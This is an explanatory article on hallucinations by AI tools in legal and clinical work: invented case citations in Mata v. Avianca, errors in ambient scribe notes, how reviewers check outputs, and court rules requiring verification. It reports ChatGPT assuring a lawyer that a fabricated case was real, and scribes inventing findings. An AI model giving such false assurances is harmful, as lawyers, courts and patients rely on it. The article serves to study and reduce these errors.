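# Checking AI errors in medicine and law: verification standards, mandatory human review and AI literacy

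## What goes wrong when doctors and lawyers use AI, and what remedies are proposed?

Doctors and lawyers use artificial intelligence (AI) to find sources, summarise records and draft documents. Many of the tools they use contain a large language model, a program that generates text from patterns in a large body of writing. Some of that text, usually called hallucination, is false or has no source, yet reads as if a competent professional had written it. Judges, colleagues and patients act on what doctors and lawyers sign, so courts, legislatures and health regulators have looked for ways to catch the errors before that happens. Three remedies come up repeatedly: standards for what a user must check, rules that require a person to do the checking, and education that makes users more sceptical.

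The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, claiming that a serving cart had struck his knee during a flight, and the airline asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as out of time. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers filed a response citing decisions that neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find. Steven Schwartz, who wrote it, had used the chatbot ChatGPT for his research. Peter LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury after reading it for style, without looking up any of the cases. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) examines one of the invented cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, in detail. It had a volume and page number, a docket number and three named appeal judges, but the page fell within a different case, the docket number belonged to another, and one of the judges sat on a different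 court of appeals. The lawyers stood by the cases even after the court had demanded copies, and Castel found that they had acted in bad faith. Damien Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which had 1,455 entries by 17 May 2026, lists a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

Medical errors of this sort are usually less dramatic. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California, tried one and graded a sample of its drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists among the errors a draft that wrongly said a patient had diabetes and another that omitted a CT scan the doctor had discussed.

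Those doctors were looking for mistakes. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI tool that summarises medical records added a false diagnosis of diabetes to a British patient's record. He had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary listed chest pain and shortness of breath. A nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test, and the patient later traced it to the AI-generated entry.

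### How the errors arise

A language model writes text one fragment at a time, selecting each from the fragments it computes are likely to follow the text so far. Case citations follow a fixed format (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, a year), and a model trained on thousands of them can supply a likely entry for every part. Nothing in that process checks the entries against the actual volume. The citation therefore looks right whether or not the case exists, and it lacks the errors that usually reveal careless work, such as a garbled abbreviation or a missing page number. The content of an invented case may be less convincing. *Varghese*, for example, starts as a wrongful death claim and turns into the complaint of a man whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

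The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes AI scribe drafts that included the words "no masses found" after test consultations in which nobody had mentioned masses. Such stock phrases are common in records of physical examinations, which is probably why this one appeared in the drafts.

Many professional products now use retrieval-augmented generation. The program searches a database for real judgments or guidelines, adds passages from them to the model's input and has the model answer from those passages. The model invents fewer names because it has real ones to copy. But the search may return an irrelevant decision, and the model still writes its own account of what the decision held and may fill gaps in the passages with likely text.

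Ambient scribes have similar limits, even though they always work from a real source, the recorded conversation. The software first transcribes the speech, and can get a drug name wrong or mix up the speakers. It then turns the transcript into a note. *For the record*, a September 2026 review of the technology, points out that this second step takes judgement about what is clinically relevant and what the note can safely leave out.

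### Four kinds of error

Courts have no settled way to classify AI errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) observes that they readily recognise fake cases and quotations but have more trouble with subtler misstatements of real law. Four categories cover most AI errors in law and medicine.

*Fabrication* is content with no source. *Varghese* is the legal example. In medicine, nine of the twenty AI scribes in the Ontario tests invented material, including blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned.

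In a *misdescription*, the AI output misstates a source that exists. A lawyer may quote words that a real judgment does not contain, or cite the judgment for a point the court did not decide. Charlotin counts seven misrepresented cases in *Mata* alongside ten fabricated ones. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* reports a medical example from Healthwatch England, a patients' watchdog. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis, but the AI tool recorded demyelination. A quick search does not catch these errors, because the case or scan exists.

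*Omissions* include the missing CT scan and the details of patients' mental health that 17 of the 20 Ontario scribes left out in at least one of two tests. The orthopaedic surgeon Alexandra Page calls omissions perhaps the most dangerous risk of scribes, because even a careful reading of the note may not reveal them. The legal equivalent is a brief that leaves out a contrary decision. In *Mata*, Castel found no evidence that LoDuca had asked his colleague whether he had come across contrary precedent.

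A *wrong judgement* is a conclusion that can be wrong even when the facts and sources are right. It is the typical failure of clinical decision support, software that offers a clinician a prediction, classification or recommendation about a patient. Scribes can also make this kind of error. In one of the *Case studies* written as guidance by Ahpra, Australia's regulator of health practitioners, the tool had added a plausible extra diagnosis to a referral letter. Checking such a diagnosis requires someone to reason about the patient again, because the answer can't be looked up. Mata's lawyers argued that a bankruptcy stay had paused the two-year limit for his claim, and Avianca replied that they had cited no existing authority for this. Even if every citation had been genuine, a lawyer would still have had to decide whether the argument was sound.

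These types of error can be hard to tell apart. A false statement that a patient has diabetes might be invented, or it might come from a remark about a relative. Taylor and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by asking doctors whether anyone had discussed the matter during the visit.

### How often the tools err

According to the UNC Law Library, *Hallucination Free?*, a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, found that legal research tools using retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. This often-quoted range comes from 2024 products, whose models are now several generations old, so it does not give the error rate of tools that law firms buy in 2026. The study did show that retrieval had not eliminated hallucinations. The library also cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, as a later example of the problem.

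At UC Davis, doctors graded 356 of the AI scribe's 7,545 drafts. They found that 64 (18%) left out something the doctor would have included, 41 (11.5%) contained hallucinations, meaning things nobody had discussed, and 33 (9.3%) wrongly included or misattributed real remarks. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often rated severe, with 9 of the 41 receiving one of the two highest severity grades, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions.

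Taylor and colleagues acknowledge most of the weaknesses in these figures. The doctors were volunteers who graded drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours afterwards. Nobody compared the drafts with a recording, so an omission that the doctor had also forgotten would have gone uncounted. The results came out in April 2026, but the tool dates from mid-2024.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a count that looks far lower. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% and omissions at a rate of 3.45%. They judged 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or management. Part of the gap between 1.47% and 11.5% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of whole notes. If each sentence independently had a 1.47% chance of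 being a hallucination, the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.9853¹⁰, or about 14%, in a ten-sentence note and about 26% in a twenty-sentence note. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower those figures, but a low rate per sentence could still mean an error in every seventh or eighth note.

*Beyond human ears* notes that the commonly reported error rates of 1% to 3% depend on whether researchers count only factual inaccuracies or also inconsistencies and omissions. Rates also depend on the task. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports that an AI scribe with a camera made 46 errors in 2,160 entries (2%) when recording simulated medication histories. Of these, 36 were incorrect content and 10 were omissions. One error recorded a prawn allergy as "no known allergies".

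Ontario's tests covered the widest range of products. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical evaluators read the resulting notes. All 20 vendors it later approved had made at least one kind of error, and 12 of the 20 AI scribes had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. The test may also have made the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight and, as the Auditor General of Ontario remarks, could have run the recordings several times. According to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*, provincial officials responded that they had received no reports of harm linked to the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, and that doctors must review the notes. The lack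 of reports is some reassurance, but harm is counted only if someone traces it to a note.

Omission is the most consistent finding across clinical studies. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that all of them left something out, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes omissions as the most common error in other research too. These findings don't show that AI drafts are worse than the notes they replace, because neither the UC Davis doctors nor the Ontario evaluators graded notes that doctors had written unaided. *For the record* reports that AI-generated notes score well for organisation and thoroughness and that reviewers often prefer them.

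### How many professionals use these tools

In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of US physicians reported using AI for at least one purpose in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The higher figure of 81% has circulated more widely, partly because the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), presents it as the share who "use" AI. The 81% includes another 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

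Physicians most commonly use AI to summarize medical research and standards of care, with 39% doing so, three times the share in 2024. Thirty per cent use it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% use it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and another 28% use it to summarize patient charts. Only 17% use it to help with diagnosis. Most medical use is therefore summarizing and drafting, where omissions and misdescriptions arise.

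Court records don't provide a comparable percentage for lawyers. As UNC Law Library points out, they include only filings in which someone noticed an error and a judge then wrote about it, so lawyers who use AI carefully never appear.

### Who answers for the document, and the three remedies

Both professions already held the person who signs a document responsible for it before language models arrived. Castel saw nothing improper in a lawyer using a reliable AI tool, just as he saw nothing improper in taking help from a junior colleague or a legal database. But he enforced Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which he said gives lawyers a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of their filings. Ahpra likewise expects practitioners to verify what an AI scribe has written. The reason is practical. A judge reading a brief, or a doctor reading a colleague's note, cannot redo all the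 work behind it, so they have to rely on someone who could have checked it, such as the lawyer with access to the judgments or the clinician who saw the patient.

A signature proves little about whether any checking took place, as LoDuca's did. The proposed remedies try to put something behind it.

Verification standards specify how an AI output should be compared with an independent source, such as the cited judgment or the patient's record. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited". This requirement is aimed at fabricated and misdescribed authorities and does not cover precedents that a brief leaves out.

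Mandatory human review requires a person to examine the output before anyone uses it and allows them to change or reject it. Its value depends on the detection rate, the share of errors that the reviewer finds, which researchers have measured in experiments with clinicians. The main threat to detection is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough scrutiny, which includes failing to notice what the output left out. Schwartz's testimony seems to describe this bias. He searched for the full text of *Varghese*, could not find it, and submitted the case anyway. He recalled thinking "Maybe it's unpublished" and "Maybe it was appealed." He gave this account in his own defence, and Castel did not believe all of it. But if it is even roughly true, Schwartz carried out the right check and explained away the result.

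AI literacy is the part of digital literacy that covers what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to check them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recommends it for clinicians because fluent, plausible output is hard to tell from an expert's, and UNC Law Library wants librarians to keep teaching it in legal research courses. The aim is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system only as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. A lawyer with calibrated trust might let a chatbot polish a paragraph but still treat a case it cites as nonexistent if no database contains it.

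## What does it take to check an AI output properly?

The work needed to check an AI output depends on the kind of error the reviewer is looking for. A citation to a nonexistent case is about the easiest error to find in either medicine or law. A reviewer can quickly look up the case in a legal database, but this shows only whether the case exists.

### Four checks on a legal citation

The simplest check is whether the source exists at the citation the brief gives. If the brief quotes the source, the reviewer has to open the judgment and confirm that the words are there. To check whether the source supports the proposition, the reviewer reads the relevant part of the judgment, separates what the court decided from what it only remarked on in passing, and compares that with the sentence in the brief. Finally, the source must still be good law, meaning that no later court has overruled it and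 no legislature has changed the statute behind it. Lawyers use a citator for this, a database that lists later decisions about a case, but they still have to judge whether those decisions affect the point at issue.

Magistrate Judge Gabriel Gorenstein had to distinguish between such errors in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a 2026 decision of a federal court in New York. The lawyer Tricia Lindsay had signed two briefs with numerous citations that the court could not find. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate*, Gorenstein called a case fabricated if nobody could find it by name, or if it was not at the cited location and had nothing to do with Lindsay's point. He excluded real, relevant cases with a wrong volume or page, correct citations with a wrong case name, and real cases on the right topic whose holding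 Lindsay had completely mischaracterised. He fined her $2,500.

Gorenstein wanted clear proof that someone or something had made the citations up, so he didn't sort errors by how much harm they do. A wrong page number wastes a few minutes of the reader's time, but a mischaracterised holding can mislead a judge who trusts the brief. Gorenstein called such citations "grossly misleading" and said they might deserve sanctions.

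Lindsay told the court that she "manually" cross-checks case names, docket numbers and citations against legal databases. Gorenstein found that claim obviously false in this case, because the check would have exposed each citation instantly. Other people's accounts of their own checking may also be unreliable. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers claimed they always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them.

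Checking that a cited source exists is a weak test, even when no AI is involved. In June 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, announced that it would not adopt a special rule on AI. Its *Court Decision on Proposed Rule* reminded lawyers to check their filings carefully and cited Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B). That rule exists, but anyone who read it would have seen that it deals with forms for notices of appeal in certain bankruptcy cases. The court apparently meant Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which covers discipline of lawyers, and dropped a digit, The National Law Review reported in September 2026. There is no evidence that AI caused the mistake. A law firm built the bankruptcy rule into its analysis of the notice, and another judge repeated the citation. The error stayed on the court's website for more than two years before The National Law Review could report a correction.

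Opposing lawyers don't reliably catch such errors either. In a case involving the company IBSpot.com, a judge in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where the company's lawyers had cited authorities that did not support the point, came from the wrong jurisdiction or did not contain the quoted words. The opposing lawyers flagged one false quotation in their response. They may have noticed more errors and chosen not to raise them, but the court could not have relied on them to identify the rest.

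The support check is also the one careful people can disagree on. The National Law Review points out that a lawyer can offer a defensible reading of a case and still lose the argument, so a reviewer may have to accept a reading she would not have chosen.

A citation can pass all three of these checks and still be out of date. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested language models on Indian law and found that they did well on established contract principles and older case law. Their rate of confident errors peaked at 31.7% on modern changes to statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act. A likely reason is that a model trained on decades of judgments has seen far more text about the old rule than about the new one. The old judgments are real and the model reports them accurately, so only a search for later law exposes the problem.

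### Notes, summaries and diagnoses

A clinician has to check an ambient scribe's draft against the consultation rather than a published source, using the recording, if the clinic has kept one, or the memory of someone who was in the room. Memory is enough to catch some errors. For example, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, report that two of three commercial scribes produced notes of telephone consultations that described a physical examination. Memory is much less useful for checking a dose mentioned once, or for noticing something the scribe left out and the doctor has also forgotten.

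A note is quicker to check against a transcript than against a recording, but the transcript may itself be wrong. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a clinic where transcription software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, Dutch for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a statement that the patient was having no fun. Those errors are easy to spot, but a swap between similar drug names would be harder to notice, and a note that followed the transcript would repeat it.

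A doctor's own note is not a reliable standard for checking an AI draft either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. Over half of the discrepancies in the larger collection were missing facts. This is a strict standard, because a concise note can properly leave things out, but it does mean that when an AI draft and a doctor's note disagree, the draft is not necessarily at fault.

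To check a summary of a patient's chart, a reviewer has to compare it with the chart, which is much longer. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions whose notes contained 2.9 million sentences, or about 580 per admission. A reviewer can trace one suspicious statement to its source fairly quickly, but checking the whole summary requires reading the notes, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

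The patient's record can show only whether a diagnosis fits what is already known. A reviewer can use the recording of a consultation to find out that an AI scribe wrote "diabetes" when nobody mentioned it. But if decision support software infers diabetes from real symptoms, the reviewer needs a blood test. Other diagnoses require a scan, another examination or time to see how the illness develops, and some of that evidence arrives only after treatment has started. A second doctor's opinion can help, but it is another judgement based on the same facts.

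### Why omissions are harder to find

A reviewer can look up a false statement, but with an omission, as Lin and colleagues put it, there is no fixed set of claims to verify. To find omissions, the reviewer must go through the source, decide which facts matter and check whether the output covers them. In law, this means searching for contrary decisions without knowing whether any exist.

Much of the difficulty in checking an AI output is deciding which details matter. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). With a written grading guide, two graders reached 0.662, although they graded a different set of details. A form with fixed fields removes much of the problem, because a missing item leaves an empty box. The medication-history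 test of a scribe with a camera used such a form, and researchers could compare every entry with a human-made reference.

Free-text summaries have no such boxes. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The ratio of omissions to hallucinations varies a great deal. In another study they cite, 47% of emergency department summaries written by GPT-4 contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

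Fox and colleagues tested whether a second AI model could do the checking. They made pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and asked the model to score each note against the transcript. Across eight versions of the test, the model gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing. Chance would be 50%. The model did better on omissions when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

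People may not share this weakness to the same degree. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors reviewing notes with planted errors caught omissions about as often as objective errors. So the experimental evidence that omissions are harder to find is strong for AI reviewers but weaker for human ones. The main reason to think people also find them harder is that checking for omissions takes extra work, which a busy doctor may skip and a study participant may not.

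### Asking a chatbot to confirm its own answer

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata*, asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it said yes. The same process produced both the citation and that reply, and nobody had looked up the case in the reporter in between. An early study described in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* found that ChatGPT, when prompted again, returned the same invented titles with different years and database numbers. A user who noticed only the repeated titles would have mistaken them for confirmation.

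Asking a different chatbot gives a better second opinion than asking the same one again, but the two chatbots' errors are not independent. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same tendency outside law and finds it stronger among more accurate models.

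Multiple-choice questions exaggerate this somewhat because they offer few ways to be wrong, whereas a reference can be invented in many ways. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely reproduced fabrications already circulating in the literature and generally made up new ones. A second model is therefore more likely to expose an invented case than a common misunderstanding of the law. A chatbot with a search tool may even find the judgment itself, which a person can then read as evidence.

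Using AI to check a document can also add errors. In *Gamez v. County of Fresno*, a California civil rights case, a lawyer told the court that hallucinations appeared in a later draft after he used an AI tool, OpenCase, to check the citations. Law360's *Gamez v. County of Fresno* (2026) reports that he avoided sanctions. The explanation for the errors is the lawyer's own, but it is a good reason to do the last check on the version that will be filed.

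### How many errors survive

Two numbers determine how many errors remain after a check. Let *p* be the probability that an item is wrong and *d* the detection rate. If the reviewer corrects whatever she finds, each item stays wrong with probability *p*(1 − *d*). For *n* items whose errors are independent of each other, the probability that at least one error survives is

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ.

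Suppose a brief has 40 citations, each with a 5% chance of being false, and a reviewer finds 90% of false citations. Before review, the brief contains two false citations on average. Each citation has a 0.5% chance of being false and missed by the reviewer, so the chance that at least one false citation remains is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. To get that below 5%, the reviewer would have to find more than 97% of the false citations.

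A second reviewer could greatly reduce the chance that an error survives. If she also finds 90% of errors, and her misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, that chance falls to about 2%. But if she reads the brief less carefully because she knows a colleague has already checked it, and finds only half of the remaining errors, the chance is about 9.5%, nearly five times as high, even though the file shows two reviews in both cases.

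The detection rate also depends on which check the reviewer makes. If half the false citations in the example are invented cases and half are real cases that don't support the point, a reviewer who confirms only that each case exists finds at most half of the false citations. Even if she does this check perfectly, the chance that she misses at least one is about 64%.

Real values of *p* can be far above 5%. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, the five models released in 2026 gave fabricated references in 35.3% of responses, and only 31.8% were correct in every field. At that rate, if a reviewer caught 90% of fabrications, a list of ten references would still have a 30% chance of containing one. That chance would again be lower if errors clustered in certain documents. Fabrication rates across all the models ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%, so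 a figure for one model is a poor guide to another.

### When a check is worth its cost

A check prevents a loss only if the item is wrong and the reviewer notices. On average, it saves *p* × *d* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that the item is wrong, *d* is the probability that the reviewer notices an error, and *L* is the loss that an uncaught error would cause. The check is worth making when it costs less than this amount.

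Suppose a check takes $30 of a lawyer's time and the only loss is a $2,500 fine like Lindsay's. With the same 5% and 90%, the check saves an average of $112.50 in fines, so it is worth doing. But a court can only fine a lawyer for an error that someone notices. If that happens one time in four, the average saving drops to about $28, less than the cost of the check, and a lawyer who thought only about fines would skip it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers now check AI-generated briefs because sanctions and damage to their reputation outweigh the cost of checking. That incentive depends on lawyers expecting to be caught. The National Law Review's count of more than 2,046 recorded cases worldwide suggests that many filers did not expect to be caught, or never made the calculation.

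The fine is also a small part of the loss. A client may lose a sound claim, and a patient may receive the wrong drug, but the lawyer or doctor has to do the checking. Whether the condition is met therefore depends on whose losses count, which is one argument for rules and sanctions.

It also gives different answers for different items. In the medication-history test, nine of the scribe's 46 errors were wrong dates of birth and one was the missed prawn allergy. A wrong date of birth can cause trouble, but the allergy error could kill, so a doctor short of time has reason to check allergies first. A lawyer might confirm that every case exists and read in full only the few that the argument depends on. This requires some idea of *p*. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that lawyers usually have no evidence about where a given tool tends to fail on a given task. Without that evidence,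 they must check everything or accept a risk they can't measure.

### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that AI may save lawyers little if they have to check everything. Generative AI, he says, has no built-in connection to the truth, and users cannot see how it reached an answer. Lawyers owe courts and clients accuracy, so they have to verify the output by hand, and the more important the output, the more thoroughly they must check it. The tool's net value is the time and money it saves minus the time and money spent on verification, and Yuvaraj expects this to be negligible in many cases. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, a commentary for a general audience, he calls this a hypothesis and accepts that the technology can be useful in some contexts.

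LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. An AI tool returns 25 citations, and checking that each case exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, which is plausible if someone has to read the cases. But a lawyer doing the research by hand would also have spent much of the ten hours reading cases. The extra work from using AI is checking cases that turn out to be invented or irrelevant and searching for anything the tool left out.

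*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, objects that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing. It also criticizes Yuvaraj for having no time-and-motion data. A lawyer replied in the comments that a case from a textbook at least exists, whereas someone can spend a long time looking for an invented one. The critique also observes that many litigators never read the cases they cite, which supports Yuvaraj's argument more than it weakens it, because proper verification would be new work for those litigators.

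The available measurements don't settle the matter. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which language models helped law students draft documents faster, but Yuvaraj already accepts that drafting gets faster. In medicine, the cardiology clinic whose software misheard pantoprazole reported about 30% less documentation time per visit in a first evaluation, even though its clinicians were checking the drafts. They caught one that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. This is evidence against a general paradox, but it comes from a single clinic. It would be stronger if we knew what share of errors the clinicians caught, because they can also save time by checking less.

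The cardiologists had just seen the patient, so they could compare most of the draft with what they remembered. Yuvaraj's lawyers often lack that advantage, and a lawyer who receives 25 unfamiliar cases has to read them. Testing the tool first can reduce that work. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows less verification where earlier testing gives a lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the results. *From Process to Evidence* warns that such tests quickly become outdated, because a model's performance can change even when its version name does not.

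## What do courts require of people who file AI-assisted documents?

A lawyer who cites an invented case in a US federal court filing breaks rules that long predate language models. The main one is Rule 11(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which applies to everyone who presents a paper to the court, including people without a lawyer. They certify, "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief" after a reasonable inquiry, that the paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay; that its legal positions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing it; that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after investigation; and that its denials have a reasonable basis.

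The list does not mention whether the cited cases exist. Judges have covered invented cases by reasoning that they are not existing law. Judge Margo Brodie did so in October 2026 in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case in Brooklyn. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026), the defence lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to find cases and had filed them without checking. Brodie held that Rule 11 requires lawyers to read the authorities they rely on and that he had violated it, but she imposed no sanction. Federal judges have discretion over Rule 11 sanctions and may impose only what is needed to deter a repeat, and a magistrate judge had already warned the lawyer. Colorado's state judges have less discretion, because the state's own Rule 11 says that a court that finds a violation "shall impose" an appropriate sanction, as quoted in Law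 Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough*.

Lawyers also owe a duty of candour, which forbids them to knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court. A lawyer who believes a chatbot does not know that the case it cites is fake, so the duty of competence covers that lawyer better. Brodie treated unchecked use of AI as a failure of competence too. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies both duties to generative AI, along with those on confidentiality, supervision and fees. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but before submitting anything to a court, the lawyer must review the citations and analysis and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. Few later court rules mention such omissions. The opinion is advisory, since it interprets model rules that bind lawyers only where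 a state has adopted them.

Courts disagree about whether these duties are enough. Some courts rely on them alone. Others have a disclosure rule, which requires filers to say whether they used AI, or a certification rule, which requires them to vouch that someone has checked what the AI wrote. A few have recently chosen an AI-neutral rule, which requires the same checks for every filing. Many judges ask for both disclosure and certification in one order.

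### Relying on the existing duties

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a special rule on generative AI but dropped it in June 2024. Haynes Boone's *Strench in Texas Lawbook* (2023) describes the proposal, an amendment to Rule 32.3. Filers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had reviewed and approved the output, including the citations and legal analysis. The court could have struck a document or sanctioned the filer for non-compliance. In its notice, reproduced in The National Law Review's *The Fifth Circuit Warned Lawyers to Verify Citations* (2026), the court warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable offence. In February 2026, without a special AI rule, it sanctioned a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* for filing unverified AI-generated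 briefing and for a lack of candour when the court asked about it.

The Illinois Supreme Court also considers the existing duties sufficient and advises judges not to make lawyers disclose AI use. But its policy is only guidance, and several Illinois judges require disclosure anyway, according to The National Law Review's *Why AI Disclosure Rules Do Not Stop Hallucinated Citations, And What Could*. Federal judges in Alexandria, Virginia, have been more consistent. In June 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema told lawyers that the court there planned no AI-specific orders, but that anyone who "ghost cites" cases should expect sanctions, according to the law firm Baker Botts (2026).

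A court can specify quite exact checks without writing a rule. In February 2026 the Tenth Circuit, the appeals court for Colorado and five neighbouring states, found a fake case in a lawyer's filing in an immigration appeal. Colorado Politics' *10th Circuit warns lawyers after finding fake case in filing* (2026) quotes Judge Paul Kelly, who saw nothing "inherently problematic" in using AI and did not sanction the lawyer. He warned all lawyers before the court that the cases they cite must exist, contain the words quoted from them, and "arguably stand for the propositions for which they are cited". But such a warning reaches only people who read the opinion. Nine months later the court put much the same checks into its rules.

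### Disclosure and certification of AI use

The Northern District of Texas has one of the plainest disclosure rules. Anyone who files a brief prepared with generative AI must disclose this on the first page, under a fixed heading, and the judge may then ask which parts AI was used for. The rule alerts the reader, but a lawyer could comply with it fully and still cite invented cases, which only Rule 11 would prohibit.

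Many judges want a certificate with AI-assisted filings. Magistrate Judge José Arteaga in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania requires filers to disclose the use of generative AI, identify precisely which portions it produced, name the tool, explain how they used it, and certify that they have verified every citation to the law or the record. Michelle Yeary, who surveyed such orders for the Drug and Device Law blog, describes several variations. Judge Olvera in the Southern District of Texas has parties certify at the start of a case, before the documents are written, that a person will check any AI-drafted language against print reporters or traditional legal databases. Judge Cronan in New York asks for a detailed description of the steps taken to verify the authorities. That is harder to sign without having done the work, and the court can test the description if a citation turns out to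 be false.

Judge Nina Wang in Colorado requires a certificate in every filing, whether or not anyone used AI. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*, everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign the certificate. If AI drafted any of the language, even language that someone later edited, they must also certify that the filer or another person reviewed it for accuracy and that the citations refer to real authorities. A plaintiff in *Hessert v. Street Dog Coalition* argued that the order violated the First Amendment by compelling speech, denied him due process and equal protection, and intruded on his confidential preparation for the case. Wang rejected these arguments in April 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Constitutional Problem with Compelling AI Disclosures in Court Filings* (2026) agrees with her, because court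 rules already compel many statements in briefs, such as word counts and certificates of service.

A few courts go further and forbid AI. The Western District of North Carolina requires a certificate that nobody used AI for the research, with an exception for AI built into traditional legal research tools. But the Stanford study found hallucinations in those tools too. The order also requires a lawyer or paralegal to check every statement and citation, which would catch a false case whether it came from those tools or from other AI.

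When judges issue their own orders on AI, lawyers may not know whether they can use it at all until the court assigns a judge. These separate orders have also led some courts to move towards a single rule.

### Florida, the Tenth Circuit and Texas

Florida, the Tenth Circuit and Texas have each written an AI-neutral rule, although the Texas rule was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. Under all three, filers make a promise by signing or filing the document, so they don't need a separate form. The rules differ in what the filer promises.

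| | Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2) | Tenth Circuit Rule 46.5 | Texas Rule 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 15 June 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Preliminary approval on 26 June 2026; no final order by 1 December |
| Existence of authorities | Must exist | Must exist | Citations must not be fabricated |
| Quotations | Not mentioned | Must be accurate | Must not be fabricated |
| Support for the point | Not mentioned | Each authority must support its proposition | Holdings must not be fabricated |
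| Main sanctions | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs, fees | Loss of the issue, striking the filing, dismissing the appeal or affirming the decision below | Reprimand, contempt, striking the filing, dismissal, costs, fees |

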